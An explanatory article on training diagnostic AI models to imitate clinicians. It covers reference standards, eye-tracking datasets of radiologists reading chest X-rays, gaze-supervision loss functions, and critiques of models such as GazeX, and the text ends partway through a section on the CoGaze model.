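# Clinician-in-the-loop AI and whose reasoning a diagnostic model should approximate

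## What could it mean for a diagnostic model to reason like a clinician?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a written history, and returns a diagnosis or a probability for one. Most are now built with machine learning, in which the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a large collection of worked examples, instead of following diagnostic rules written by hand. Clinicians very often supply the answers in those examples. When they do, the finished model imitates clinicians, whether or not its developers thought of it that way.

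Many of these systems have a clinician in the loop, who reviews, corrects or approves the output before it affects a patient. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes this as an arrangement in which software offers a clue, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and the clinician accepts or rejects it. The paper places it between systems that do the whole task, with people at most monitoring them, and systems that help with parts of the thinking while the clinician does the task, for instance by laying out the options and their consequences.

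It seems natural to want a diagnostic model to reason like the clinician it advises. It is less obvious what that would involve, because a developer has to decide what to copy and from whom.

### How a model gets its right answers

Developers train a diagnostic model on many cases, each with an answer attached. For each case, the program produces an output, computes how far it is from the answer, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers then test the model by comparing its outputs with the attached answers on new cases. The answer treated as correct, in training or testing, is the reference standard, which many papers call the "ground truth". *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* notes that the 2024 update of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, dropped that phrase. According to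 Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, it was dropped because an assigned label may itself be uncertain.

According to the primer *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, the standard can come from tissue under a microscope, a follow-up examination, a different kind of scan or the patient's later course. It can also come from people who read the image, in which case the developer has to choose whether to use one reader or several, and novices or experts.

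*CheXpert* (2019) presents a widely used collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A rule-based program produced the training labels by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings. For the 500 test studies, five radiologists examined the images themselves, and their consensus was the standard for judging both the model and three other radiologists. Radiologists also labeled those 500 studies from the reports, and the two sets of labels do not always match. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) attempts to close this gap.

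Four measures are used throughout this field. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that a test flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it doesn't flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the disease higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Kappa measures agreement between two readers beyond chance. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance.

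In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a commercial detector of lung nodules (small round spots that are sometimes early cancers) on 577 X-rays from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial in heavy smokers. Some co-authors were from the company that sells the detector. It flagged 56 of the 65 X-rays with nodules, a sensitivity of 86%, with a specificity of 85% and an AUROC of 0.93. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, tends to be lower than raw agreement. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite two specialists who independently read 1,717 dental X-rays and agreed on 78% of teeth, with a kappa of only 0.56, which implies that they would have agreed on about half by chance.

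When a developer uses them to grade a model, all of these numbers depend on the reference standard, because the standard determines which cases count as diseased.

### Four things to copy

In a hypothetical case, a smoker's chest X-ray shows a faint round shadow, partly behind a rib. Five radiologists read it separately. Reader A puts the probability of a nodule at 80% and reports one. Reader B puts it at 30% but also reports it, because she would rather order several needless scans than miss a tumour. Reader C puts it at 40% and leaves it out, because he reports only what he thinks is more likely than not. Readers D and E, at 15% and 10%, also leave it out. Four months later, a CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays, shows a 9 mm nodule in that spot. Over the following year, the nodule does not grow and nobody diagnoses cancer.

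The readers' decisions, which hospital records already contain, are the easiest thing to copy. For A and B the decision is "nodule", and for the others it is "no nodule".

A model could also copy where a clinician looks. C may have looked at the shadow for a second while E never did, and an eye tracker would record the difference even though both men filed the same report. Some developers train a model to match such recordings as well as the correct label.

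Beliefs are harder to determine. A belief here is the probability a clinician assigns to a diagnosis given what they have seen, and a decision threshold is the probability above which they act. C assigns the nodule a higher probability than B does, but only B reports it, because B has a lower threshold. A model that copies their decisions therefore learns a mixture of what they believe and how cautious they are, and the labels don't separate the two. Beliefs also change as evidence arrives. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* describes reasoning as a process in which clinicians generate, test and revise hypotheses. For example, an old X-ray showing the same shadow might change all five readers' beliefs.

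Stated reasoning is the explanation a clinician writes down or says aloud. D might note "vessel crossing a rib". Explanations are attractive because they seem to show the steps, but they can be incomplete or missing even when the judgement is good. Sokol and colleagues recount how nurses in neonatal intensive care correctly identified infants with life-threatening infections before any blood results, but could not explain how they did it. Researchers had to go through individual incidents with them to recover the cues, some of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) draws on the standard psychological account in which physicians balance rapid pattern recognition against deliberate analysis. If that account is right, a written explanation probably records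 the analysis better than the pattern recognition.

The alternative to all four is to predict what happens to the patient, such as the CT finding, a biopsy or a cancer diagnosis within a year, instead of copying anyone. Clinicians still influence this data because they decided who got the scan.

### Whom to copy

Even with the decision as the agreed target, the five readers suggest several people for the model to imitate. One option is a single named clinician. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The problem with the 'truth'* that when one expert radiologist labels all the training images, the model may replicate that radiologist's opinion in every instance. This is usually an unintended result of staffing, but it can also be the aim. Sokol and colleagues imagine "digital twins" of individual clinicians, which a colleague could consult for a second opinion or compare to find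 points of disagreement.

The average clinician does not correspond to any real clinician. If a developer pools routine reports from many radiologists, and two in five of them would report a shadow like this one, the output that scores best under the usual training objectives is 0.4. None of the five readers gave that answer, and it also differs from their average belief, which is 0.35.

A specialist panel's verdict on a disputed finding depends on the rule for combining its members' readings. A majority vote makes the faint shadow, which two of five readers marked, a negative. Yoo and colleagues had two radiologists and counted a nodule only if both agreed on it. In *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules*, a study of CT scans, five chest radiologists marked nodules and the researchers kept those that at least three had marked. They put anything marked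 by only a minority on an exclusion list, a rule that would remove the faint shadow and other hard cases from the test. Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the five *CheXpert* readers were unanimous about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 232 of 500 studies.

Finally, a developer can aim at the written protocol that clinicians are meant to follow. For example, the department's protocol might call for a CT whenever a reader suspects a noncalcified nodule of 4 mm or more. Some clinicians would welcome a model that checked their decisions against it. Participants in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* wanted AI to confirm their decisions, not offer novel advice, where guidelines already settled the matter. But protocols can themselves depend on clinicians' habits. The international definition of sepsis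 in children requires a suspected infection. Sokol and colleagues note that in practice this means a physician ordered a microbiological test, and physicians are known to order too many of these tests.

The table sets out what each choice would make of the one X-ray.

| Target | Right answer for the faint shadow |
|---|---|
| Reader A's decision | Nodule |
| Reader E's decision | No nodule |
| Reader C's attention | Rest on the shadow for about a second |
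| Reader D's stated reasoning | Vessel crossing a rib |
| Average decision | 0.4 |
| Average belief | 0.35 |
| Panel majority | No nodule |
| Panel majority, minority findings excluded | None; the case leaves the test |
| Protocol | Order a CT |
| CT four months later | Nodule |
| Cancer within a year | No cancer |

The CT is the best standard for many purposes, but the nodule could have appeared during the four months, in which case the three readers who left it out were right at the time. Cancer diagnoses raise a related problem. In the trial data of Yoo and colleagues, 48 people were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of their first X-ray. Two radiologists who had the patients' later images and cancer details found a malignant nodule on only 34 of those X-rays, some other suspicious sign on 3, and nothing suspicious on the remaining 11. A model would be penalized for missing those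 11 cancers if it were graded on diagnoses, but not if it were graded on readers.

A developer's choice of standard can even reverse the ranking of two models. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography*, trained one network on American X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports, and another on Korean X-rays with labels that radiologists had confirmed on CT. The first network scored higher when graded on the report labels, with an AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.63, but lower on X-rays from another Korean hospital with CT as the reference, at 0.71 versus 0.88. Some of this reversal is surely because each network did better on images from the country where its training images were taken. On Vietnamese X-rays that radiologists had labelled without CT, the CT-trained network still scored higher,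 but only by 0.78 to 0.73.

### Why imitation became the default

Sokol and colleagues attribute the habit of copying clinicians to the difficulty of saying, before any programming begins, what intellectual task a medical AI system should perform. Human decisions offer what the article calls a "tractable proxy objective" because developers can optimise a model directly to match them and then benchmark it against human experts. When researchers choose test problems, data availability and ease of scoring also favour matching human decisions.

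A model can predict a proxy accurately even when the proxy is the wrong target. One of their sample questions, whether a patient's treatment will continue in five days, is well defined and can be answered from the records. But by some estimates they cite, more than 98% of newborns who get antibiotics for possible sepsis are treated unnecessarily or for too long, so a model that perfectly predicted doctors' prescriptions would learn to overtreat. They also object that decision support typically gives clinicians a ready-made conclusion with an explanation attached, which competes with their own judgement.

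This perspective article reports no experiment, so its account of why the field settled on imitation is an interpretation by people who work in it. There is independent evidence that the practice is common in at least one area. Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation at the root tips of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was either a human reading of the same image the model received or impossible to determine.

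### What imitation might gain and lose

There are other arguments for copying clinicians besides convenience. A model trained only on labels may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. In the classic example, patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest drain, so a model can score well by detecting the drain. Training that also rewards the model for focusing on the areas a radiologist looks at might make it rely less on such shortcuts. Imitation might also make the model's reasoning easier to check, because a clinician may find a faulty step more quickly when the reasoning follows a familiar pattern. And it might help when data are scarce, since an eye-tracking record or a written explanation carries more information per case than a yes-or-no label. Small datasets are common, and the median in the dental studies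 was 312 images. Experiments can test all of these claims about how models and people behave.

The first objection to copying clinicians is that the model can be no better than they are. On chest X-rays, that limit could be low. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* cites a study in which three radiologists working unaided found between 69% and 86% of suspicious nodules. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites rates of missed lung cancer from 5.3% to 90.0% across 14 studies. With a range that wide, the choice of whom to copy, and on which patients, must matter a good deal.

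Alkhattab and Bokhary put the ceiling into a formula. A test against human readings measures the chance that the model flags what the reader flagged. Patients care about the chance that it flags disease. Suppose the model has picked up nothing about the disease except what the readers' labels carry. Its true sensitivity to the disease is then

Se_true = Se_H × Se_AI + (1 − Se_H) × (1 − Sp_AI)

where Se_AI and Sp_AI are the model's reported sensitivity and specificity against the reader, and Se_H is the reader's own sensitivity to the disease. The first term covers the cases that the reader caught and the model matched. The second covers those the reader missed and the model flagged anyway, at its false-positive rate. On a single digital dental X-ray, readers caught 27% of the lesions that microscopy confirmed. A model with a reported sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would then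 detect 0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.02, or about 26% of disease.

They are right to present this as a scenario, because the assumption can be wrong in a way that favours the model. Texture measurements have identified diseased regions that looked normal to people reading the X-ray, so the image contains some information that a model could use but a human label leaves out.

A separate worry is that a model may inherit clinicians' biases. Sokol and colleagues single out anchoring, where a doctor sticks to a first impression despite later evidence, and premature closure, where a doctor settles on a diagnosis before gathering the necessary information. Records of such decisions look like any other records, so a model fitted to them may perpetuate the errors. The extent should depend on the kind of error. Majority voting, which Deslandes and colleagues mention as a way to dampen inconsistent labels,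 should partly cancel slips that differ from reader to reader, but it will not remove a habit that most readers share.

A clinician in the loop is supposed to catch the model's errors, but that protection weakens if their errors are correlated, meaning that both err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The figures from Yoo and colleagues allow a rough check. Of the 65 X-rays with nodules, the algorithm missed 9 and the trial's radiologists missed 8. Only 1 was missed by both, about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Of the 48 cancers, the algorithm missed 12 and the radiologists missed 7. Both missed the same 4, compared with about 2 expected by chance. These numbers are tiny, and the algorithm was not purely imitating clinicians, because it had learned partly from cases confirmed by tissue samples. Some of the overlap probably comes from the images themselves,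 since 11 of the cancers were not visible on the X-ray.

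## How is a model trained to look where clinicians look?

Hospital records hold radiologists' decisions and reports, but not where they looked. A developer who wants a model to copy a radiologist's gaze has to record it with an eye tracker, a camera that follows the pupil and cornea to work out where on a screen the person is looking. Software then reduces the recording to fixations, short pauses of the eye on one spot, and blurs them into an attention map, a grid of weights that shows how long the radiologist looked at each part of the image. The developer may also match stretches of the recording to the findings the radiologist dictated. The last step, called gaze supervision, is to add a term to the training loss, the number that training reduces, so that the loss is lower when the model's own attention map resembles the radiologist's, as well as when its label is right.

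### Recording a reading

This research often uses two public datasets of chest X-rays. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) describes the smaller one, EGD-CXR. A single radiologist read 1,083 X-rays in 38 sessions and dictated a report on each. The images were split equally between normal chests, pneumonia and heart failure. The labels for the two diseases came from the patients' discharge diagnoses, which rest on more than the X-ray. An X-ray counted as normal only if the discharge diagnoses included nothing likely to show on it and the original radiology report mentioned no abnormality. The radiologist knew only that the patients had come through an emergency department. He named pneumonia and heart failure much less often than the original hospital reports had, and the researchers think this was because he had no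 clinical information.

*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the larger dataset, which has 3,032 gaze recordings of five thoracic radiologists reading 2,616 X-rays. All five read the same 109 images, in sets of 59 and 50, and then each read a separate set of about 500. Only the 109 shared images can be used to compare how different radiologists look at the same X-ray. Both datasets use X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one Boston hospital, so together they cover six readers and one hospital's patients.

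The recordings differ a good deal in precision. The REFLACX tracker took 1,000 samples a second. Before reading, the radiologist looked at 13 targets on the screen so that the system could match eye position to screen position, and in the main phase the experimenter repeated this at least every 25 cases. The average error was 0.44 degrees, or about half a centimetre on the screen. The EGD-CXR tracker took 60 samples a second. To check it, the researchers inserted a white dot at random points, 59 times in all. The recorded gaze was off by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 vertically, on a screen 1,080 pixels high. If an X-ray fills the screen and covers 40 cm of the patient, the vertical error is about 2 cm, roughly twice the width of the 9 mm nodule in the earlier example.

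Next, software finds the fixations. The REFLACX system detected saccades, the fast eye movements between fixations, using thresholds that included a speed of 35 degrees a second. It treated each interval between saccades, apart from blinks, as a fixation with a position, a start and an end. The radiologists could zoom and pan, so the researchers also converted each position on the screen into a position on the X-ray.

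### From fixations to a map

A fixation is a point, but the tracker is imprecise, so researchers usually spread each one out. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues place a bell-shaped blob on every fixation and make it stronger the longer the fixation lasted. The value of the map at a point p is

A(p) = Σ dᵢ × exp(−|p − fᵢ|² / 2s²)

where fᵢ is the position of fixation i, dᵢ is its duration and s is the width of the blob. They set s to one degree of visual angle, a little over a centimetre on the screen.

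They also checked whether such a map contains information about disease. After dictating, the radiologists drew ellipses around the abnormalities they had found. The attention maps had an average correlation of 0.380 with the ellipses, while a single map of average gaze over all the shared X-rays, shifted to fit each patient's chest, had a correlation of 0.326. Gaze on a particular X-ray therefore carries some information about that patient, but most of the match comes from radiologists' habit of looking at the lungs and heart. A model could resemble a reader fairly closely by learning that habit alone.

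### Matching gaze to findings

A gaze map of the whole reading also combines everything the radiologist was looking for. Dictation can help separate the findings, because people tend to look at a thing shortly before they name it. In REFLACX, radiologists were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, make a map of the radiologist's fixations for each finding. A rule-based program searches the transcript for sentences that mention the finding. For each one, the map uses the fixations from 1.5 seconds before the sentence starts, but no earlier than the start of the previous sentence, until the end of the last mention. If a radiologist starts a sentence at 20 seconds and finishes saying "pleural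 effusion" at 23, the map for pleural effusion uses the fixations between 18.5 and 23 seconds. Two findings in the same sentence get the same map.

The researchers chose this window by trying many and keeping the one whose maps best overlapped the ellipses. They measured overlap as the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The best window scored 0.233, which is low, but the radiologists did not always agree closely with each other either. When several of them marked atelectasis on the same X-ray, their ellipses overlapped by 0.29 in the first shared set and 0.37 in the second, compared with 0.75 for an enlarged heart. The researchers estimate that it takes about seven X-rays with gaze data to teach a model as much about locating findings as one with hand-drawn ellipses. Collecting gaze data could still take less extra expert time than drawing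 ellipses if hospitals recorded it during routine work.

### Where gaze enters the model

The most direct option is to give the model the clinician's gaze as an extra input. In *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion*, Moradizeyveh, Hanif and colleagues (2025) stack the attention map on the X-ray, like an additional colour channel, and pass both through one network. Karargyris and colleagues tried a version that keeps the order in which the clinician looked at different areas. One part of the network encodes the X-ray, another encodes a series of attention maps from successive moments, and the model combines the two before it classifies the image.

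Both designs need a radiologist at an eye tracker for every new patient. They also make the model less independent of that radiologist. The EGD-CXR radiologist made significantly more fixations on diseased X-rays than on normal ones, so even the number of fixations is a clue to what the radiologist thought. A model given gaze data is therefore partly given the radiologist's opinion, which is a drawback if it is meant to catch the radiologist's mistakes.

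The alternative is to use gaze only during training, as a target. In a second experiment, Karargyris and colleagues used a network with two branches, one that classifies the X-ray and one that predicts the radiologist's attention map. The training loss is a weighted combination of the two branches' errors. For a new patient, the model takes only the X-ray as input and produces both a diagnosis and a map of where a radiologist would probably look.

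The two branches share their early layers but not their final ones, so the model could draw a convincing gaze map while its diagnosis depended on something else, such as a chest drain. The 2023 design by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues ties the two together more tightly. It divides the X-ray into 1,024 cells and computes, for each cell j, a probability pⱼ that the cell shows a given finding. The probability for the whole image is then

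C = 1 − Π (1 − pⱼ)

which is high if at least one cell is confident. Where there is a gaze map, the loss pushes the cells inside the gazed-at area towards 1 and all the others towards 0. The cells that learn from the gaze are therefore the same ones that produce the diagnosis.

Developers can also use gaze data for pretraining, in which they train a model on one task before training it for another. *Seeing through experts' eyes* uses this approach for its GazeX model. A model can also learn to predict the sequence of fixations, or the purpose behind each one.

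| Use of gaze | What the model needs for a new patient | Eye tracker at time of use? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra input | X-ray and the reader's gaze | Yes |
| Target for the attention map | X-ray | No |
| Pretraining task | X-ray | No |
| Sequence to predict | X-ray, sometimes with its report | No |
| Input for predicting the reader's intention | X-ray and the reader's gaze | Yes |

### A composite gaze loss

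Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes on the Image*, present one of the more elaborate targets. Their model learns from X-rays, outlines of anatomical regions, transcripts and fixations, and a small decoder turns its internal representation into an attention map. Their loss compares this map with the reader's in four ways at once:

L_gaze = w × [MSE + KL + (1 − ρ) + D]

MSE, the mean squared error, compares the maps point by point. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, treats each map as a probability distribution and measures how poorly the model's distribution approximates the reader's. The correlation ρ compares the overall pattern, regardless of how strong either map is. D is the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, divided by the image's diagonal. Each term captures differences that the others can miss. For example, a map with one bright spot in the middle can have the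 same centre of mass as a map with two at the sides, but their correlation would be poor.

The factor w gives noisy recordings less influence. It equals √N × q, where N is the number of fixations and q is a quality score. A recording with 100 fixations counts twice as much as one of equal quality with 25. The researchers also gradually increase the influence of gaze during training.

This weighting applies to a whole recording. It can reduce the influence of a reading in which the tracker lost track of the eye, but it cannot identify a clean recording of a radiologist who overlooked something. It may also give diseased X-rays more weight in training if other readers, like the one in EGD-CXR, fixate more often on them.

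The total loss is the classification loss, plus 0.1 times a term that aligns the different kinds of data, plus 0.3 times L_gaze. Riju and colleagues describe this as giving 60% of the training signal to the labels and 30% to gaze, but the weights in their formula work out to about 71% and 21%. The real shares depend on how large each term is during training.

After training, the correlation between the model's attention and the radiologist's was 0.31 on average, compared with 0.20 for a version without transcripts or gaze. The model's attention thus became more like a radiologist's, but the resemblance is still loose. It is not entirely clear whether the model needs an eye tracker when in use. Riju and colleagues state that all their test results came from the X-ray alone, but also that the full gains require gaze. They may mean only that training requires it.

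### Four regions and an overlooked lesion

A small example shows what a gaze loss rewards. Divide an X-ray into four regions, and suppose that the reader spent 70% of the time on the first and 10% on each of the others, so the gaze is g = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). For a model with attention m, the KL term is

KL(g‖m) = Σ gᵢ × ln(gᵢ / mᵢ)

If the model's attention matches the reader's exactly, the penalty is 0. If the model spreads its attention evenly, with 0.25 on each region, the penalty is 0.7 × ln(2.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.4), or about 0.45.

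Now suppose there is a lesion in the second region, which the reader barely viewed. The model detects it and shifts its attention to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The penalty rises to 0.7 × ln(7) + 0.1 × ln(1/7), or about 1.17, so the model is penalized more for finding what the reader missed than for spreading its attention evenly. The other terms mostly have the same effect. For instance, the correlation between the two maps is now −1/3, so that term adds 1.33.

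(The formula in *Eyes on the Image* first passes both maps through a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into shares. Applied to these four numbers as they stand, it would flatten them and shrink the penalties to about 0.04 and 0.10. The order would stay the same.)

The penalty arises because the model has a fixed total of attention, so attending more to the second region leaves less for the others. The KL term penalizes the model for withdrawing attention from the first region, but doesn't directly forbid it from attending to the second. A model that divided its attention as (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) would receive a penalty of only 0.25, less than for an even spread. The grid of cells has no fixed total, so each cell could in principle have high confidence independently of the others, but there the loss directly penalizes high confidence in cells outside the gazed-at area.

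The classification loss can push the model toward the lesion instead. Suppose the total loss is the log loss for the diagnosis plus 0.3 times the KL term. A model that copies the reader's gaze and gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.50 has a loss of 0.69. Looking at the lesion adds a weighted KL penalty of 0.35, so it lowers the total loss only if it raises the model's probability for the correct diagnosis above 0.71. An obvious lesion would probably do that, but a faint one might not. This also assumes that the label is right. If the label comes from a report by the same reader, who left the lesion out, both parts of the loss push the model away from it.

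However, little gaze on a region does not always mean the radiologist missed something there. Moradizeyveh and colleagues cite research in which experts used a wider field of vision than novices when looking for abnormalities. A radiologist might notice an enlarged heart without resting their eyes on its border, but the gaze loss would still train the model to rely less on that region.

### Predicting the path and the purpose

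An attention map discards the order in which the reader looked at things, but models that predict scan paths try to keep it. In *Modeling radiologists’ cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin*, Awasthi, Vu and colleagues (2025) present MedGaze, which takes an X-ray and its report and predicts up to 50 fixations in order, each with a position and a duration. They intend it mainly for teaching, so that trainees can follow an expert's route across an image. Because MedGaze needs the report, it shows how a radiologist might look for findings already described in it, rather than searching for disease by itself.

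Radiologists take different routes, and MedGaze is supposed to allow for this. For each fixation it produces a mean μ and a log-variance λ, and draws the horizontal position as

x = μ + ε × exp(λ/2)

where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. It does the same for the vertical position and the duration. In principle, λ should be large where readers differ.

The published training loss does little to teach the model how much readers disagree. It is the absolute distance between the predicted and recorded values, and random scatter around a prediction can only increase that distance on average. The loss therefore favours a small spread, however much the readers disagree. It also handles disagreement poorly when the model makes a single guess. If half the readers start in the left lung and half in the right, predicting a first fixation over the spine gives the same average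 horizontal error as predicting one in either lung, although no reader started over the spine.

In *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025) present RadGazeIntent, a model that estimates which of 13 findings a radiologist was looking for at each fixation. Each estimate uses only the X-ray and the fixations recorded up to that point. The researchers hope this could support interactive systems that respond to what a radiologist is currently checking.

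Nobody recorded the radiologists' intentions, so Pham and colleagues infer them from the timing of the dictation, under three different assumptions. The first is that radiologists look for everything at once. If a radiologist finishes a sentence about an enlarged heart at 8 seconds and one about a pleural effusion at 14, a fixation at 5 seconds counts towards both findings, and one at 10 seconds counts only towards the effusion. The second is that radiologists work through a checklist, so each finding has its own stretch of time and a fixation counts towards the finding whose stretch it falls in. The third is a hybrid in which radiologists do a general scan for the first second and then work through the checklist.

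RadGazeIntent did about equally well on all three. On the EGD-CXR recordings, its F1 score was 70% for looking at everything at once, 72% for the checklist and 71% for the hybrid. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found. RadGazeIntent beat the other models tested each time. But these are incompatible accounts of what the same radiologist was doing, and we cannot tell from similar scores which is correct. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that intention cannot be observed directly in this data. Their labels also depend on what the radiologist said. Reader C in the earlier example looked at the faint shadow for about a second and left it out of his report. If he never mentioned it, no label would show that he had considered a nodule, and his fixations on the shadow could count towards some other finding.

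### Making do with six readers

A few thousand recordings are very little data for a modern image model, and researchers begin by removing the worst of them. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues discarded recordings with a blink longer than 3 seconds or more than 15% of samples lost to blinks, as well as two in which the tracker had registered the radiologist's glasses as eyes. Riju and colleagues combined both datasets and excluded 184 of 3,689 studies for corrupt images, broken gaze tables or missing identifiers. Aligning the different kinds of data left 2,877 studies, of which 1,984 were for training.

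The developer then augments the remaining data by showing the model altered copies of each X-ray, for example rotated, shifted, enlarged or slightly blurred, so that it does not memorize the originals. This adds images but no new readers, because every copy uses the gaze recorded from the same person.

Training on X-rays without gaze data also helps. The grid model trained on 1,724 X-rays with gaze data and 187,519 with only a label. When a label-only X-ray is positive for a finding, the loss requires the model to predict the finding confidently in at least one cell, but doesn't specify which. MedGaze similarly learns from images and reports in the MIMIC data before it learns from gaze.

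Another approach is to predict gaze where none was recorded. The two-branch network of Karargyris and colleagues can draw an attention map for an X-ray that has no eye-tracking data. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues describe a glaucoma system that also predicts a map of where an expert would look, then refines the map and uses it to classify the image. Predicted gaze can be generated for any number of images with little effort, but it imitates a few readers, and any habit the gaze-predicting model picked up from them will spread to every image it labels.

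Finally, researchers pool gaze data from different readers. Riju and colleagues, Awasthi and colleagues, and Pham and colleagues all use both datasets, and the first two merge them into a single training set. In the four-region example, suppose a second radiologist reads the same X-ray and does look at the lesion, with gaze (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The attention that minimizes the average KL penalty over both readers is the average of their maps, (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Pooling therefore raises the target attention on the lesion from 0.1 to 0.4. If both readers had overlooked it, pooling would not have helped.

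Like the average decision in the earlier example, the average also matches no actual reader, and a model trained on it cannot distinguish two people with different habits from one person who always checks both places. A model fitted to pooled data from six radiologists is not a digital twin of any of them, in Sokol and colleagues' sense.

There is some evidence that differences between radiologists' gaze habits matter. When Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues applied their gaze-matching method to EGD-CXR, the model located findings no better than one trained without gaze. Their timing rules may have suited the five REFLACX radiologists but not the one who read EGD-CXR. But that radiologist also used a slower tracker and saw a different mix of patients, and the dataset was smaller, so the comparison can't show whether the radiologist's habits caused the result. The 109 X-rays that all five REFLACX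 radiologists read allow a fairer comparison of personal habits, since they were all read on the same tracker.

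## Does copying clinicians' gaze make a model more accurate or safer?

Models trained on clinicians' gaze often score a few percentage points higher than similar models trained without it, though some score no higher and a few score lower. It is less clear whether the gaze itself causes the gains, because researchers have rarely compared it with a substitute. The experiments below also test models on their own, so they don't show whether a clinician using one would miss less.

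### GazeX and its five radiologists

GazeX, the model in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, is built on Qwen2-VL, a general-purpose model that accepts images and writes text. The researchers trained it on recordings from the five REFLACX radiologists, then adapted it to write chest X-ray reports, answer questions about X-rays and mark where findings are.

*Seeing through experts' eyes* first checked whether the radiologists shared habits that a model could learn, using 41 X-rays that all five had read. An earlier preprint of the paper reports that the average correlation between readers' gaze paths was 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. One radiologist's path therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in another's, and personal habit could explain much of the rest.

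Attention maps gave much higher figures. Cosine similarity averaged above 0.9 between two radiologists' maps and 0.87 between GazeX's maps and the radiologists'. But high scores are easy to get on this measure. In the earlier four-region example, a map that spreads attention evenly has a cosine similarity of 0.69 to the reader's map, even though it contains no information about the patient.

To prepare the training data, the researchers took each abnormality that a radiologist mentioned and collected the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the mention. They grouped these into clusters and made a short video in which the clusters appear on the X-ray in order. GazeX learns from this material through three modules, each of which is a training exercise:

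- **Fine-grained visual perception.** The model receives a written finding and predicts where the gaze clusters for it are and how far they extend.
- **Gaze trajectory mimicking.** The model learns to connect the videos with the radiologists' findings and full reports.
- **Sequential dependency awareness.** The model receives the video frames in shuffled order and has to restore the original order.

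In ablation tests, precision, recall and F1 fell whichever module the researchers removed, and fell most when they removed the second or third.

These results are good evidence that the modules help, but weaker evidence that gaze does. The second module pairs X-rays with radiologists' dictated findings, so dropping it removes both text and gaze. A more informative test, which the paper's main text does not include, would keep all three modules but replace the gaze data with gaze recorded on other patients' X-rays. The third module does involve shuffling, but only as a puzzle for the model to solve, and the ablations do not include a version trained on a meaningless order.

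The paper also compares GazeX with Qwen2-VL, which the researchers trained to predict where radiologists looked. GazeX's predicted gaze positions correlated with the real ones at about 0.63 on both axes, compared with 0.44 and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL. This shows that GazeX is better at predicting gaze, which is a different skill from diagnosis.

To compare diagnostic errors, the researchers used a majority vote of the radiologists' reports as the reference standard. GazeX missed 27% of the findings that passed the vote, and the radiologists missed 20% on average. The comparison favours the radiologists because their own reports determine which findings count. If all five read an X-ray, a finding passes only when at least three of them report it, so their average miss rate cannot exceed 40%, while GazeX could miss every finding.

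The majority vote is also hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper. In one case, GazeX reported an opacity behind the heart that only one of the five radiologists had mentioned. The researchers present this as a sign that the model can pick up findings that individuals leave out, but under their majority vote the finding would be a false positive. Only evidence from outside the five reports, such as a CT scan, could show whether the opacity was real.

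The abstract says that GazeX enables "transparent and safe human-AI collaboration". Later in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet measured its effects on miss rates, false-positive rates or reporting speed, which will require prospective studies with readers. Their test data also contained no rare diseases. For now, the case for safety rests on the idea that clinicians can check the model's findings more easily when they see the image regions those findings are based on.

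### Small and uneven gains

A second large model, CoGaze, gives a clearer estimate of how much gaze adds. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Like Radiologists*, 2026) trained it on 240,422 chest X-rays, of which only 1,711 (0.7%) had gaze recordings. For those, a gaze loss trains the model to match each part of the radiologist's dictation to the area the radiologist was looking at. CoGaze also receives the patient's history and the reason for the X-ray, and it does not need gaze after training.

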